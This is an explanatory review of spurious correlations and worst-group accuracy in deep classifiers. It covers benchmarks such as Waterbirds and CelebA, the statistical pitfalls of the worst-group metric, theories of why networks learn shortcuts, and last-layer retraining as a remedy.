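# Spurious correlations, worst-group accuracy and penalties on learned features in deep classifiers

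## What is a spurious correlation, and how is worst-group accuracy measured?

A spurious correlation is a correlation in the training data between the label and a property of the input that does not determine the label. A classifier that relies on this correlation can have high average accuracy and still fail on the few examples where it does not hold.

*Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2020) introduced a dataset called Waterbirds to study this failure. The task is to classify the bird in an image as a waterbird or a landbird. The researchers made the images by cutting birds out of one photo collection and pasting them onto scenes from another. Seabirds and waterfowl, such as albatrosses, pelicans and mallards, count as waterbirds, and every other species counts as a landbird. The water backgrounds are oceans and natural lakes, and the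 land backgrounds are bamboo and broadleaf forests. In the training set, 95% of the waterbirds appear over water and 95% of the landbirds over land.

The shape of the bird is a *core feature* (some papers say *invariant feature*), which determines the label wherever the bird is. The background is a *spurious feature*, which correlates with the label in training but does not determine it. A *group* consists of all examples that share a label and a value of the spurious feature, so two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. *Mind the GAP* (2024) lists the group sizes, and its training and test counts match those in *ExMap* (2024).

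| Group | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 467 | 2,255 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 466 | 2,255 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 133 | 642 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 133 | 642 |

Landbirds on water and waterbirds on land are the *minority groups*. They are rare in training, and their backgrounds point to the wrong label. A rule that classifies images by background alone gets 4,555 of the 4,795 training images (95%) right, but it gets every waterbird on land wrong.

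Ordinary training, known as *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), minimises the average loss over the training examples, and the 240 minority images contribute little to that average. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a standard image network this way, it reached 97.3% average accuracy on new images, with the groups weighted as in the training set, but only 60.0% on its worst group, where random guessing between the two classes would get 50%. The network had classified every training group almost perfectly, so its accuracy on the training data did not reveal the problem.

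Such a network has two parts. The *backbone* φ turns an image x into a list of numbers called features, h = φ(x). The *head* is a single linear layer that turns those features into one score per class, Wh + b. In ResNet-50, the 50-layer network used in most of the image experiments, h has 2,048 entries, so W is small compared with the rest of the model. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) uses this split because the features may hold information about both bird and background even when the head weights those features badly.

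### Worst-group accuracy and group DRO

Let Acc_g(f) be the share of test examples in group g that a classifier f labels correctly. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of these shares:

$$\mathrm{WGA}(f) = \min_{g} \mathrm{Acc}_g(f)$$

The background rule has a worst-group accuracy of zero. As long as the images within each group stay of the same kind, accuracy on a future test set cannot fall below the worst-group accuracy, whatever the mix of the four groups. This guarantee covers only groups that someone has defined and labelled. If the network also relies on the colour balance of the ocean photographs, worst-group accuracy over groups defined by bird and background may not reveal it.

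*Group DRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, is a training method that aims at the worst group directly. It minimises the average loss of whichever group has the highest:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{g}\ \frac{1}{n_g}\sum_{i \in g} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here θ is the network's weights, ℓ is the loss on one example and n_g is the number of training examples in group g. The algorithm of Sagawa and colleagues also keeps a weight for each group. At each step it draws a group, multiplies that group's weight by a factor that grows exponentially with the loss, and rescales the group weights to sum to one. It then updates the network, scaling the update by the drawn group's weight. Group DRO needs a group label for every training example, but not for the images it later classifies.

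The group DRO formula alone does not guarantee higher worst-group accuracy than ERM. A network large enough to fit every training example drives the loss of all groups to nearly zero, and the two methods then have the same solution. On CelebA, a set of celebrity faces, both reached a worst-group accuracy of 41.1% under ordinary settings. When Sagawa and colleagues added a strong penalty on the size of the weights, worst-group accuracy rose to 86.7% with group DRO and fell to 37.8% with ERM.

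### The benchmark datasets

CelebA is the other image dataset that nearly everyone uses. The label is hair colour, blond or not, and the spurious feature is gender. *Mind the GAP* counts 1,387 blond men among the 162,770 training images, or just under 1%. *Elastic Representation* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2025), which introduced the feature penalty ElRep, reports that women make up over 93% of the blond examples. Unlike Waterbirds, CelebA was not built to contain a spurious correlation, and blond men are as rare in its test set as in its training set.

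CivilComments is a collection of online comments that a classifier must label as toxic or non-toxic. The spurious feature is the mention of a demographic identity, such as a religion or a race. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) explains that the usual evaluation combines eight identities with two labels to give sixteen groups, which overlap because a comment can mention several identities. A coarser version has four groups, defined by the label and whether the comment mentions any of the eight identities.

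In MultiNLI, the input is a pair of sentences, and the label records whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Negation words such as "never" are correlated with the contradiction label in the training data, so the smallest of the six groups consists of pairs whose second sentence contains a negation word but follows from the first.

In MetaShift, the task is to classify images as cats or dogs, where the cats are mostly indoors and the dogs mostly outdoors. However, the name is used for more than one test. Yazdan Parast and colleagues train on images of cats on beds and sofas and dogs on benches and bikes, then test on images of both animals in front of shelves.

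ColorMNIST consists of handwritten digits in red or green. According to *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026), the two classes are usually digits 0–4 and digits 5–9, and colour is the spurious feature. Many versions also contain deliberately wrong labels.

*Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) gives training sizes for all six datasets. The last column of the table below shows K, a measure from *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024).

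| Dataset | Label | Spurious feature | Training examples | Smallest group | K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Type of bird | Background | 4,795 | 56 | 1.32 |
| CelebA | Blond or not | Gender | 162,770 | 1,387 | 2.39 |
| CivilComments | Toxic or not | Identity mentioned | 148,304 | 1,003 | 1.00 |
| MultiNLI | Relation of two sentences | Negation words | 206,175 | 1,521 | −0.15 |
| MetaShift | Cat or dog | Indoors or outdoors | 2,276 | 196 | 0.18 |
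| ColorMNIST (80% correlation) | Digit class | Colour | 30,000 | 3,002 | 0.80 |

K addresses a weakness of worst-group accuracy, which is that a group can score badly just because its examples are hard. Bell and colleagues train one model with ERM and another with extra weight on small groups. K is the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that the second model gives to the correct labels of the worst test group to the probability that the first model gives them. A large K means that the spurious correlation causes much of the difficulty. By this measure, CelebA and Waterbirds do test for reliance on a spurious correlation, whereas MetaShift and MultiNLI mostly do not. This seems a little harsh on MultiNLI to me, since group DRO raised its worst-group accuracy from 66.4% to 77.7% in the tuned comparison of Sagawa and colleagues.

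 That gain of eleven points suggests that the imbalance between groups does some of the harm on MultiNLI too.

Methods also rank differently across benchmarks, so success on one is weak evidence of success on another. In results that Bell and colleagues took from an earlier comparison of 22 methods, the best method on Waterbirds came second to last on NICO++, another image benchmark.

On CivilComments, the gap between average and worst-group accuracy can reflect both hard examples and a spurious correlation. In *WILDS* (2020), the benchmark collection that includes the usual version of the dataset, ERM scored 92.2% on average over the test set and 56.0% on the worst group. Some of that 36-point gap may come from comments that any model would often misclassify. Group DRO reached 70.0% on the worst group, so at least 14 points of ERM's worst-group error were avoidable.

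### Two ways to report average accuracy

Half of the Waterbirds test images belong to minority groups, compared with 5% of the training images. Sagawa and colleagues balanced the backgrounds in the test set because it would otherwise have held too few waterbirds on land to measure accuracy on that group reliably. "Average accuracy" can therefore mean either accuracy over the test set or the average of the group accuracies weighted by each group's share of the training set, and the two can differ widely.

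Take an imaginary classifier that gets 99% of landbirds on land right, 80% of landbirds on water, 70% of waterbirds on land and 95% of waterbirds on water. Its worst-group accuracy is 70%. With the groups weighted by their training counts, its average is

(3,498 × 0.99 + 184 × 0.80 + 56 × 0.70 + 1,057 × 0.95) / 4,795 ≈ 97%.

Counting correct answers on the raw test set gives

(2,255 × 0.99 + 2,255 × 0.80 + 642 × 0.70 + 642 × 0.95) / 5,794 ≈ 88%.

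Sagawa and colleagues state in their appendix that they average the accuracies of the test groups, weighting each group by its share of the training set. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022) uses the same weighting. This weighted average estimates *in-distribution* accuracy, which is accuracy on new data with the same group proportions as the training set.

The choice of average can even reverse the sign of a change. Suppose a new training method raises the imaginary classifier's accuracy from 70% to 90% on waterbirds on land, and lowers it from 99% to 95% on landbirds on land. The training-weighted average falls by 2.7 points while the raw test average rises by 0.7, so one paper could report a loss and another a small gain for the same predictions.

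Published tables do not always show which average they use. Park and colleagues list ERM on Waterbirds at 84.1% average and 69.1% worst-group accuracy, figures they took from an earlier benchmark. If that average used training weights, the network would have classified at most about 85% of the majority images correctly, even though the background alone is enough to classify them. The 84.1% is therefore almost certainly a raw test average. The ElRep figures for Waterbirds in the same table come from Wen and colleagues, so the averages in that column may not all be computed the same way.

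CelebA's training and test sets have similar group proportions, so the question hardly arises there. In the version of ColorMNIST that Park and colleagues use, by contrast, the test set reverses the link between colour and class, and ERM averages 38.2% accuracy on it, which is worse than guessing.

### Why the minimum is noisy

A test set is a sample, so each group's measured accuracy has a sampling error. For a group of n examples with true accuracy p, the standard error is √(p(1−p)/n). With 642 waterbirds on land in the test set and a true accuracy of 70%, the standard error is 1.8 percentage points. If the test set had kept the training proportions, only about 64 of its waterbirds would have been on land, and the standard error would have been 5.7 points.

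The CelebA test set contains 180 blond men, so a single photograph changes the group's accuracy by more than half a percentage point. More examples can't be made by pasting images together, as they can for Waterbirds. Sagawa and colleagues report standard deviations of 2.3 to 3.7 points for worst-group accuracy on CelebA and 1.1 to 1.9 on Waterbirds, compared with 0.2 or 0.3 for average accuracy.

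Those figures cover only the variation due to the test sample. Retraining the same model with a different random seed adds more. Across repeated ERM runs on CivilComments in *WILDS*, the standard deviation was 0.1 points for average accuracy and 3.6 points for worst-group accuracy. *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy* (2021) gives worst-group accuracies on CelebA of 79.7 ± 3.7% for ERM and 75.6 ± 7.7% for the method of *Just Train Twice* (2021), which trains a second model with more weight on the first one's mistakes. The ERM baseline on CelebA also differs between papers, from 41.1% in the first experiments of Sagawa and colleagues to 62.6% in the table of Park and colleagues and 79.7% in *Simple data balancing*. Differences in tuning and in when training stops probably explain much of that range, and a new method can look impressive or useless depending on which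 of these baselines it is compared with.

Taking the minimum also biases worst-group accuracy downward. If four groups of 180 examples each have a true accuracy of 90%, each measured accuracy has a standard error of 2.2 points, and the lowest of the four averages about 87.7%. The bias shrinks when one group is clearly the worst, because that group then has the lowest measured accuracy almost every time.

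Marchenko and Somov (2026), in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, measured these effects on language models, comparing prompts instead of training methods. Their groups were all the same size, so small groups cannot fully explain the effects. When they resampled their CivilComments test data, the worst group remained the worst in fewer than half of the resamples. They also took a fixed set of MultiNLI predictions and split the examples at random into ten groups. Of 22 prompts, 17 showed a significant gain in accuracy over all the examples, but none showed a significant gain in the minimum accuracy over the ten random groups.

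*Stylized Meta-Album* (2025) points out that worst-group accuracy also tends to drop as the number of groups grows, and proposes a less brittle measure based on several of the worst groups. In *Bitrate-Constrained DRO*, every method had lower worst-group accuracy on CivilComments when evaluated on 72 groups instead of 16. The 72 groups included the original 16, so no method could have scored higher.

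Noise matters most when researchers choose the best of several results. Park and colleagues select each method's best checkpoint by its worst-group accuracy on validation data, which for Waterbirds is measured on 133 images of waterbirds on land. Their own method then scores 91.2% on the test set, and a rival scores 91.0%. If the worst group is one of the two with 642 images, the difference is about one photograph. Comparing models on the same images cancels part of the error, but choosing the best of many results adds to it. Marchenko and Somov tried 36 prompts on CivilComments, and the best improved worst-group accuracy by 1.9 points, while chance alone would have produced a best improvement of about 2.7 points.

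## Why do networks trained on imbalanced or limited data rely on spurious features?

A network could fit the whole Waterbirds training set using only the birds, but networks trained with ERM also use the background. The 95% correlation does not fully explain this, because the background adds no information once the bird is known. Most of the proposed explanations apply even to a linear classifier with two features, which makes the arithmetic short.

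### The first steps of training

Let y be the label, +1 for a waterbird and −1 for a landbird, and let a be the background, +1 for water and −1 for land. The classifier receives two numbers for each image:

$$x = (b_c\,y,\; b_s\,a)$$

The constants b_c and b_s are the strengths of the core and spurious features, or how large each one is in the input. The background matches the label (a = y) in a share α of the training examples, and the remaining examples form the minority groups. The classifier computes a score w·x and predicts "waterbird" when the score is positive. The score multiplied by y is the *margin*, which is positive for a correct prediction and larger for a more confident one.

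Training starts from w = 0 and lowers the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−margin)), by gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the weights a small step in the direction that reduces the average loss fastest. At the start every margin is zero, so every example pulls on the weights with the same force. The first step therefore follows the average of yx over the training set:

$$w \propto \big(b_c,\; b_s(2\alpha - 1)\big)$$

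The factor 2α − 1 appears because the minority examples cancel part of the majority's pull on the background weight.

If b_c = 1, b_s = 2 and α = 0.95, the weights are proportional to (1, 1.8). Up to the same constant factor, a majority example has a margin of 1 + 3.6 = 4.6 and a minority example has a margin of 1 − 3.6 = −2.6, so the classifier gets the minority example wrong. In general, the first step misclassifies the minority whenever b_s²(2α − 1) > b_c². When α = 0.95, this happens if the background is more than about 5% stronger than the bird.

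Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a similar result for neural networks so wide that their output is almost a linear function of their weights. Their condition is β_s(2α − 1) > β_c, where β_s and β_c are the strengths of the two features. They call it the simplicity bias condition, after the tendency of networks to learn simple features before complex ones. They don't define the strengths in their main text, but the toy example gives the same condition if β stands for b². When the condition holds, for an initial period of training the expected loss is below log 2, the loss of an even guess, for majority examples and above log 2 for minority examples. The theorem does not guarantee that this period lasts long.

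Fazla and Hashemi also tracked a ResNet-50 during training on Waterbirds. Every few epochs (passes over the training data), they gave it images of landbirds on land in three forms: the full image, the bird alone and the background alone. The scores for the background alone converged much faster than those for the bird alone.

Further training can correct an early mistake, because misclassified examples have the largest losses and soon affect the weight updates most. Suppose the toy example uses the exponential loss, e^(−margin), which behaves much like the logistic loss but is easier to analyze. The background's contribution to the score settles at ½ ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 1.47, while the bird's contribution keeps growing, roughly as the logarithm of training time. Once the bird's contribution passes 1.47, the classifier gets every minority example right. But logarithmic growth is slow, so real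 training may stop before that point.

Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) call this effect *statistical skew* in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. They prove that the ratio of the spurious part of the score to the core part shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t, where t is training time, and shrinks more slowly when the correlation is stronger.

They also isolated the effect in neural networks. They made two copies of each training image, one with an added cue that matched the label and one with a cue that contradicted it, so the cue carried no information about the label. For a second training set, they repeated the matching copies until these outnumbered the others ten to one. Repeating an image adds no new point for the classifier to separate, but it changes the average that the first training steps follow. Both a fully connected network trained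 on handwritten digits and a ResNet trained on small photographs from CIFAR10 relied more on the cue after training on the second set.

### Memorising the exceptions

Real images contain many details besides the bird and the kind of background, and a network can use them to memorise individual examples. We can add this to the toy example by giving each minority example a private noise direction of length R, which is an extra input that equals R for that example and zero for all others. The classifier can then correct its score on one minority example through that example's private direction without changing its score on any other example.

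Whether training leads to such a solution depends on the size of the weights. When a linear classifier can separate the training data, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges in direction to the *max-margin classifier*, which has the smallest weight norm (the square root of the sum of squared weights) that gives every training example a margin of at least 1. The table compares two ways to reach that margin with k minority examples, keeping b_c = 1 and b_s = 2.

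| | Core feature only | Shortcut plus memorisation |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on bird and background | (1, 0) | (0.2, 0.4) |
| Weight on each private direction | 0 | 1.6/R |
| Margin of a majority example | 1 | 1 |
| Margin of a minority training example | 1 | 1 |
| Margin of a new minority example | 1 | −0.6 |
| Squared norm | 1 | 0.2 + 2.56k/R² |

The shortcut gives minority examples a margin of 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6, so each example's private direction has to add 1.6 to reach 1. This adds 2.56/R² to the squared norm per memorised example. At R = 10, the total squared norm stays below 1 for up to 31 minority examples, so the shortcut is the solution with the smaller norm. It classifies the whole training set correctly but gets every new minority example wrong, because it has no weight on that example's private noise.

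This comparison covers only two solutions, and the weights with the smallest norm usually combine them. Minimising the norm over all possible weights at R = 10 gives a classifier that misclassifies new minority examples if the training set contains 18 or fewer minority examples. With more than 18, the bird outweighs the background, although the background keeps some weight.

The toy example also suggests why larger models might do worse. Random noise with d independent coordinates of unit size has a length of about √d, so R² grows in proportion to d. Doubling d halves the squared weight norm needed to memorise an example, so the shortcut remains the smaller-norm solution for up to twice as many minority examples.

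*An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) reports that, on CelebA and Waterbirds, enlarging a model well past the size needed to fit the training set perfectly (overparameterisation) reduced average error but raised worst-group error. This happened even though the training loss gave extra weight to the minority groups. Two properties of the data drove the effect: the relative sizes of the majority and minority groups, and the strength of the spurious signal relative to its noise.

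The accompanying theory compares the norms of two linear classifiers, as the table does. In that model the core feature is noisy too, so a classifier that relies on it must also memorise some examples, including majority ones. The classifier that relies on the shortcut has the smaller norm when it has fewer examples to memorise. Giving minority examples extra weight fails in a large model because it doesn't change which solution has the smallest norm. Discarding majority examples does change this, since the core-based classifier then has fewer examples to memorise. In the experiments, discarding them gave lower worst-group error.

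Nagarajan and colleagues show that classifiers can rely on spurious features even when the core feature is not noisy. They consider tasks that ought to be easy, in which a linear function of the core features separates the classes perfectly and the spurious feature has only two values. When they fitted max-margin classifiers to digits using the core features alone, the classifier's norm grew with the number of training examples. They do not prove that the norm must grow, but suspect that it does because larger datasets contain more of the rare, difficult examples.

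As a result, the core features can separate a small minority group with a much smaller norm than the whole training set. A classifier can use the background for the majority and the core features mainly for the minority, and still have a smaller norm than one that ignores the background. Nagarajan and colleagues call this difference in norms *geometric skew*. Let r be the norm needed to separate the minority alone divided by the norm needed to separate everything, both using core features only. If the background takes the values ±1, the max-margin classifier's weight on it, w_s, satisfies

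$$1 - 2\sqrt{r} \;\le\; w_s \;\le\; \frac{1}{r} - 1$$

For r = 0.04, the weight on the background is at least 0.6. Changing the background then moves the score by at least 1.2, enough to turn a correct prediction with a margin of 1 into a wrong one. For r = 0.9, the weight is at most 0.11. Between these values of r the bounds are loose, and the lower bound is positive only when r is below 0.25.

In the digit experiment, the researchers raised the correlation between the cue and the label in the training data from none to perfect, then tested on images in which the cue always pointed to the wrong class. The max-margin classifier's accuracy fell steadily as the correlation rose.

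### Gradient starvation

Under the logistic loss, an example with margin m is weighted by 1/(1 + e^m) in the gradient. This weight is 0.5 at the start of training and 0.018 once the margin reaches 4. If the background alone gives the majority examples large margins, those examples, which make up 95% of the training set, soon contribute almost nothing to further learning. The network then has to learn about birds mostly from the few images whose backgrounds are typical of the other class.

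*Gradient Starvation* (2020) develops this idea into a theory and illustrates it with a network of 500 hidden units that separates two classes of points in a plane. In one version of the data, no straight line separates the classes, and the network learns a curved boundary that uses both coordinates. In the other, the points are shifted slightly, which leaves a narrow gap between the classes along the horizontal axis. The network now uses only the horizontal coordinate, even though this puts the boundary very close to the data. Longer training, weight decay, dropout, batch normalisation and a different optimiser did not restore the curved boundary.

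The formal definition compares trained networks on slightly different data. Feature i starves feature j if making i stronger in the data reduces the trained network's response to j. In symbols, with s_i the strength of feature i and z_j* the response to feature j at the end of training,

$$\frac{d z_j^*}{d(s_i^2)} < 0$$

The paper proves that a stronger feature reduces how much a network learns a weaker one. The proof assumes two classes, two slightly coupled features, logistic loss with weight decay, and a network wide enough to behave as a linear function of its weights.

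These assumptions limit what the theorem can explain about Waterbirds. The theorem's "features" are directions obtained by decomposing a matrix that records how each weight affects each training prediction, and one direction may mix bird and background. The theorem shows that the response to the weaker feature falls, but not that it falls to zero.

The experiments moderately support the theory of gradient starvation. Over ten runs on CelebA, ERM averaged 94.6% accuracy but only 40.4% on the worst group. Spectral decoupling, a penalty that the same paper derives from the theory, raised worst-group accuracy considerably. On ColorMNIST, ERM scored 91.1% in training and 23.7% on a test set with the colours mostly reversed. The ColorMNIST result is weaker evidence because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. The shape of the digit could therefore predict at most 75% of the labels,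 while colour predicted 80% to 90% of them in training, so ERM would favour colour even without starvation.

Starvation can also be useful. If the weaker features are mostly noise, failing to learn them protects the network from overfitting.

### The preference for large margins

In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute reliance on spurious features to the tendency towards max-margin solutions. They study tasks in which the core feature determines the label. The most accurate classifier for the training distribution then ignores the background, and it stays accurate under any other mix of groups. ERM could find this classifier, but its tendency to maximise the smallest margin leads it to one that uses the background.

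Their linear model resembles the toy example, with noise in every example instead of only in the minority:

$$x = (B z,\; y,\; \delta)$$

Here z is a spurious feature that equals the label y with probability ρ, B is a scaling factor greater than 1, and δ is a vector of random noise. In the main experiment, with ρ = 0.9 and B = 10, the researchers trained a linear classifier with 300 inputs on 1,000 examples. It fitted the training set perfectly, with a loss of about one billionth. Its accuracy was below 40% on test data in which the spurious feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time, and had not improved after 50,000 epochs. The classifier was correct on about 90% of new majority examples but only about 30% of new minority ones.

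Puli and colleagues prove that this happens with high probability when the minority makes up less than a tenth of the training set, the number of inputs is large compared with the number of minority examples, and B is large enough. The spurious feature then influences the max-margin classifier more than the core feature does, and accuracy on new minority examples is at most 50%. The theorem doesn't specify its constants, so we can't use it to check whether a given dataset meets the conditions.

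The proof shows how a classifier can memorise minority examples even when no example has a noise direction to itself. The classifier's weights on the noise are the sum of the minority examples' noise vectors, each multiplied by its example's label. The noise in a minority training example matches one term of this sum exactly, which raises that example's margin in proportion to the number of dimensions d. The noise in a majority example matches the sum only by chance, so that example's margin changes by an amount that grows as √d. When d is large, a single set of weights corrects the minority examples and has little effect on the majority examples.

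This result shows that shortcut learning does not require more weights than training examples, since the classifier had 300 weights for 1,000 examples. Memorisation could still be part of the explanation, because the training set had only about 100 minority examples and the classifier had more than enough weights to memorise those, though perhaps not the whole set.

A preference for large margins does harm when noise or geometric skew gives the classifier an easy way to handle the minority. Nagarajan and colleagues point out that with only the two features and no noise, the max-margin classifier ignores the background completely, however strong the correlation. Puli and colleagues propose to counter this harm with margin-control losses, which penalise margins above a chosen threshold.

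### Evidence that networks memorise minority examples

If a network memorises minority images, it should classify them well in training but badly at test time. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, found this pattern in most of their experiments. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights in nine settings. Eight of these used training sets of 800 images, with only eight images from each minority group, and came from four datasets in two versions each. In one version the spurious feature correlated with both classes, and in the other a single group was rare.

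The table gives worst-group accuracy in training and then on test data. Squares consists of artificial images in which the network must judge the brightness of a small square. Camelyon17 contains images of tissue with or without cancer, and Follicles contains microscope images of ovarian follicles at two stages of growth.

| Dataset | Spurious feature | Two minority groups | One minority group |
|---|---|---|---|
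| Squares | Background brightness | 100% → 1.8% | 100% → 12.0% |
| CelebA (smiling or not) | Opacity of a watermark | 12.5% → 7.3% | 100% → 1.0% |
| CelebA (blond or not) | Gender | 100% → 38.2% | 100% → 40.6% |
| Camelyon17 | Colour cast of the hospital's images | 100% → 9.2% | 100% → 42.1% |
| Follicles (natural proportions) | Size of the follicle | 49.4% → 48.1% | – |

In seven of the nine settings, the network classified every minority training image correctly, but its worst-group test accuracy ranged from 1.0% to 42.1%. Test accuracy was close to zero in some settings with simple cues, such as background brightness and watermark opacity, and higher when the cue was gender, which a network has to infer from many details of a face.

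The two exceptions show that a network can rely on a shortcut without memorising the training images that contradict it. In one version of the smiling task, the network got only one of the eight images in its worst training group right, and on Follicles it did almost equally badly in training and at test time. Delzer and Bender trained one network per setting and kept the checkpoint with the highest average validation accuracy, which favours shortcuts when the validation data contain the same correlation. Even so, the size of the drop is hard to explain without some memorisation.

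Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, looked for memorised images in a fully trained network. Kumar reasoned that a memorised prediction depends on details of one image, so it should change more easily when the image is altered than a prediction based on a rule that covers many images. Kumar trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds, blurred every training image and flagged those whose predicted class changed. The blur removed fine detail but preserved coarse shapes and colours.

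The test, which used no group labels, flagged 70.7% of the landbirds on water and 69.6% of the waterbirds on land, compared with 7.3% of the landbirds on land and 3.5% of the waterbirds on water. Minority groups made up 169 of the 462 flagged images (37%), compared with 5% of the full training set.

Kumar then split each class into flagged and unflagged images and retrained the network, drawing equally from the four sets. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%. The same procedure with the true groups reached 85.8%. These figures come from one dataset and one random seed, and Kumar did not test other amounts of blur, but the 23.5-point gain is much larger than the usual variation on Waterbirds.

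The result shows that blurring can find many minority images, but it is weaker evidence that the network memorised them. Blurring a waterbird in a forest removes the bird's details and leaves the green background, so a network that used both the background and a genuine rule about birds would also change its prediction to "landbird". A network that had only memorised its minority training images would have very low accuracy on new ones, but Kumar's first network correctly classified 57.3% of the new waterbirds on land and 77.8% of the new landbirds on water. It had clearly learned something about birds that applied to new images.

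### How the amount of data changes what a network learns

In the toy example, the number of minority examples matters as well as their share. At R = 10 and a minority share of 5%, the shortcut is favored over the other solution in a training set of 600 examples (30 from the minority) but not in a set of 6,000 (300 from the minority).

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, reach a similar conclusion by counting bits instead of norms. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The description has two parts: the rule that the network learns, and the corrections needed wherever the rule predicts the labels imperfectly. For a rule p and N training examples, the total cost is

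$$L(p) + N \cdot D(p)$$

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example. A simple but unreliable rule has a small L and a large D. It gives the shortest description when N is small, and a more complex and accurate rule takes over when N is large enough.

In Waterbirds, a rule that uses only the background is right for 95% of the training images, so encoding the labels with it takes about 0.29 bits per image, or roughly 1,370 bits for all 4,795 images. Listing the 240 exceptions would take about the same number. A perfect rule based on the bird would need none of these bits, so it would give a shorter total description only if the rule itself took fewer than 1,370 bits more to describe than the background rule. With ten times as many images in the same proportions, the limit would be about 13,700 bits.

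However, more data can sometimes shift a network towards the spurious feature. Marty and colleagues also consider a complex spurious feature that predicts the training labels better than the core feature does. In this case, a network with little data uses the core feature because it is simpler, but switches to the spurious one with more data. Reliance on the core feature may therefore peak at an intermediate amount of data.

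They tested both cases with images of handwritten digits. The shape of the digit was the core feature, its colour was a simple spurious feature, and watermarks drawn from banks of random patterns were a complex one. To estimate the description length of a rule, they measured how much extra loss a network accumulated while learning it from a growing dataset. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network learns it from few examples. They then trained networks on datasets of different sizes and recorded the size at which reliance switched from one feature to another. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976.

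This strongly supports the theory in a setting built to test it. However, each candidate rule used a single feature, while the trained networks moved gradually from one feature to another and used both during the transition. Photographs also contain many features that each predict the label only partly, and the theory doesn't yet cover those. The theory does suggest that pretraining might help because a rule about birds takes fewer additional bits to describe once a network has learned to recognise shapes.

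### Where the explanations disagree

Findings on model size differ partly because the training methods differ. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* found that larger models had higher worst-group error when the loss gave extra weight to minority groups. Pham, Chan and colleagues, in *Effect of Model Size on Worst-group Generalization*, tested ResNet, VGG and BERT models under ERM and found that larger models did no worse on the worst group and sometimes did better. The two findings may be compatible. Under ERM, errors on the minority add little to the average loss, so a small model can fit the data well on average and still have poor worst-group accuracy, which leaves little room for a larger model to do worse. When the minority gets extra weight, a small model has to use the core feature to reduce the loss, while a large model can memorise the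 minority examples instead.

The theories also differ on whether longer training helps. Statistical skew fades as training continues, but very slowly. Geometric skew and the margin argument concern the solution that training approaches in the limit, so under those accounts further training does not remove the shortcut. However, that solution alone cannot explain why repeating the majority images ten times increased reliance on the cue. Both kinds of skew probably operate in real networks.

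Researchers also disagree about whether the core feature determines the label. Puli and colleagues assume that it does in CelebA, since hair colour is visible in the picture. Delzer and Bender note that CelebA's labels are inconsistent and sometimes wrong. If the hair-colour labels are unreliable, gender may help predict them, in which case even the most accurate classifier for the training distribution would use gender. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* includes such noise in its theory, and *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves for linear regression that relying on a spurious feature can improve in-distribution performance. The assumption that the core feature determines the label fits Waterbirds better, because its makers pasted birds of known species onto the backgrounds.

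The explanations also imply different things about what a biased network has learned. If gradient starvation is the main cause, the network stops learning about birds once the background has made the loss small, so its features may contain little information about birds. Under the memorisation and margin arguments, a network can have good features for birds and still give them too little weight in its final score.

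## Is the fault in the learned features or in the final layer?

A biased network may lack good features for birds, or it may have them but give them too little weight. To find out which, researchers keep the backbone and train a new final layer on data in which the background does not predict the label. If worst-group accuracy rises sharply, the features already contained the information about birds.

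### Deep feature reweighting

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained an ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 on Waterbirds with ERM. It scored 73.8% on the worst group of ordinary test images, but 93.7% when the same birds appeared on plain grey. A second network, trained without any minority images, scored 38.4% and 94.0% on the same two tests. A network trained on grey backgrounds scored 95.5% on the grey images, so both biased networks had learned to recognise birds almost as well as it had.

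Their method, *deep feature reweighting* (DFR), has four steps:

1. Train the whole network with ERM on the ordinary, imbalanced training set.
2. Discard the head and compute the features of held-out examples, which played no part in the first step.
3. Keep every held-out example from the smallest group and draw the same number at random from each of the others.
4. Fit a new linear head to these balanced features by logistic regression.

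On Waterbirds, the balanced set has only 532 images (133 per group), while each image has 2,048 features. A head with that many weights can easily overfit, so the researchers penalise the sum of the absolute weights, which sets many of them to zero. They also repeat the last two steps with ten random draws and average the resulting heads. Without the penalty, worst-group accuracy was 87.7% instead of 92.9%.

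The table gives worst-group accuracy, then average accuracy with the groups weighted as in the training set.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% / 98.1% | 92.9% / 94.2% | 91.4% / 93.5% |
| CelebA | 46.9% / 95.3% | 88.3% / 91.3% | 88.9% / 92.9% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% / 82.8% | 74.7% / 82.1% | 77.7% / 81.4% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% / 92.1% | 70.1% / 87.2% | 69.9% / 88.9% |

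DFR roughly matched group DRO on three of the four datasets, and it needs group labels only for the held-out data. The comparison is slightly in DFR's favour because DFR trains on validation examples that group DRO uses only for tuning.

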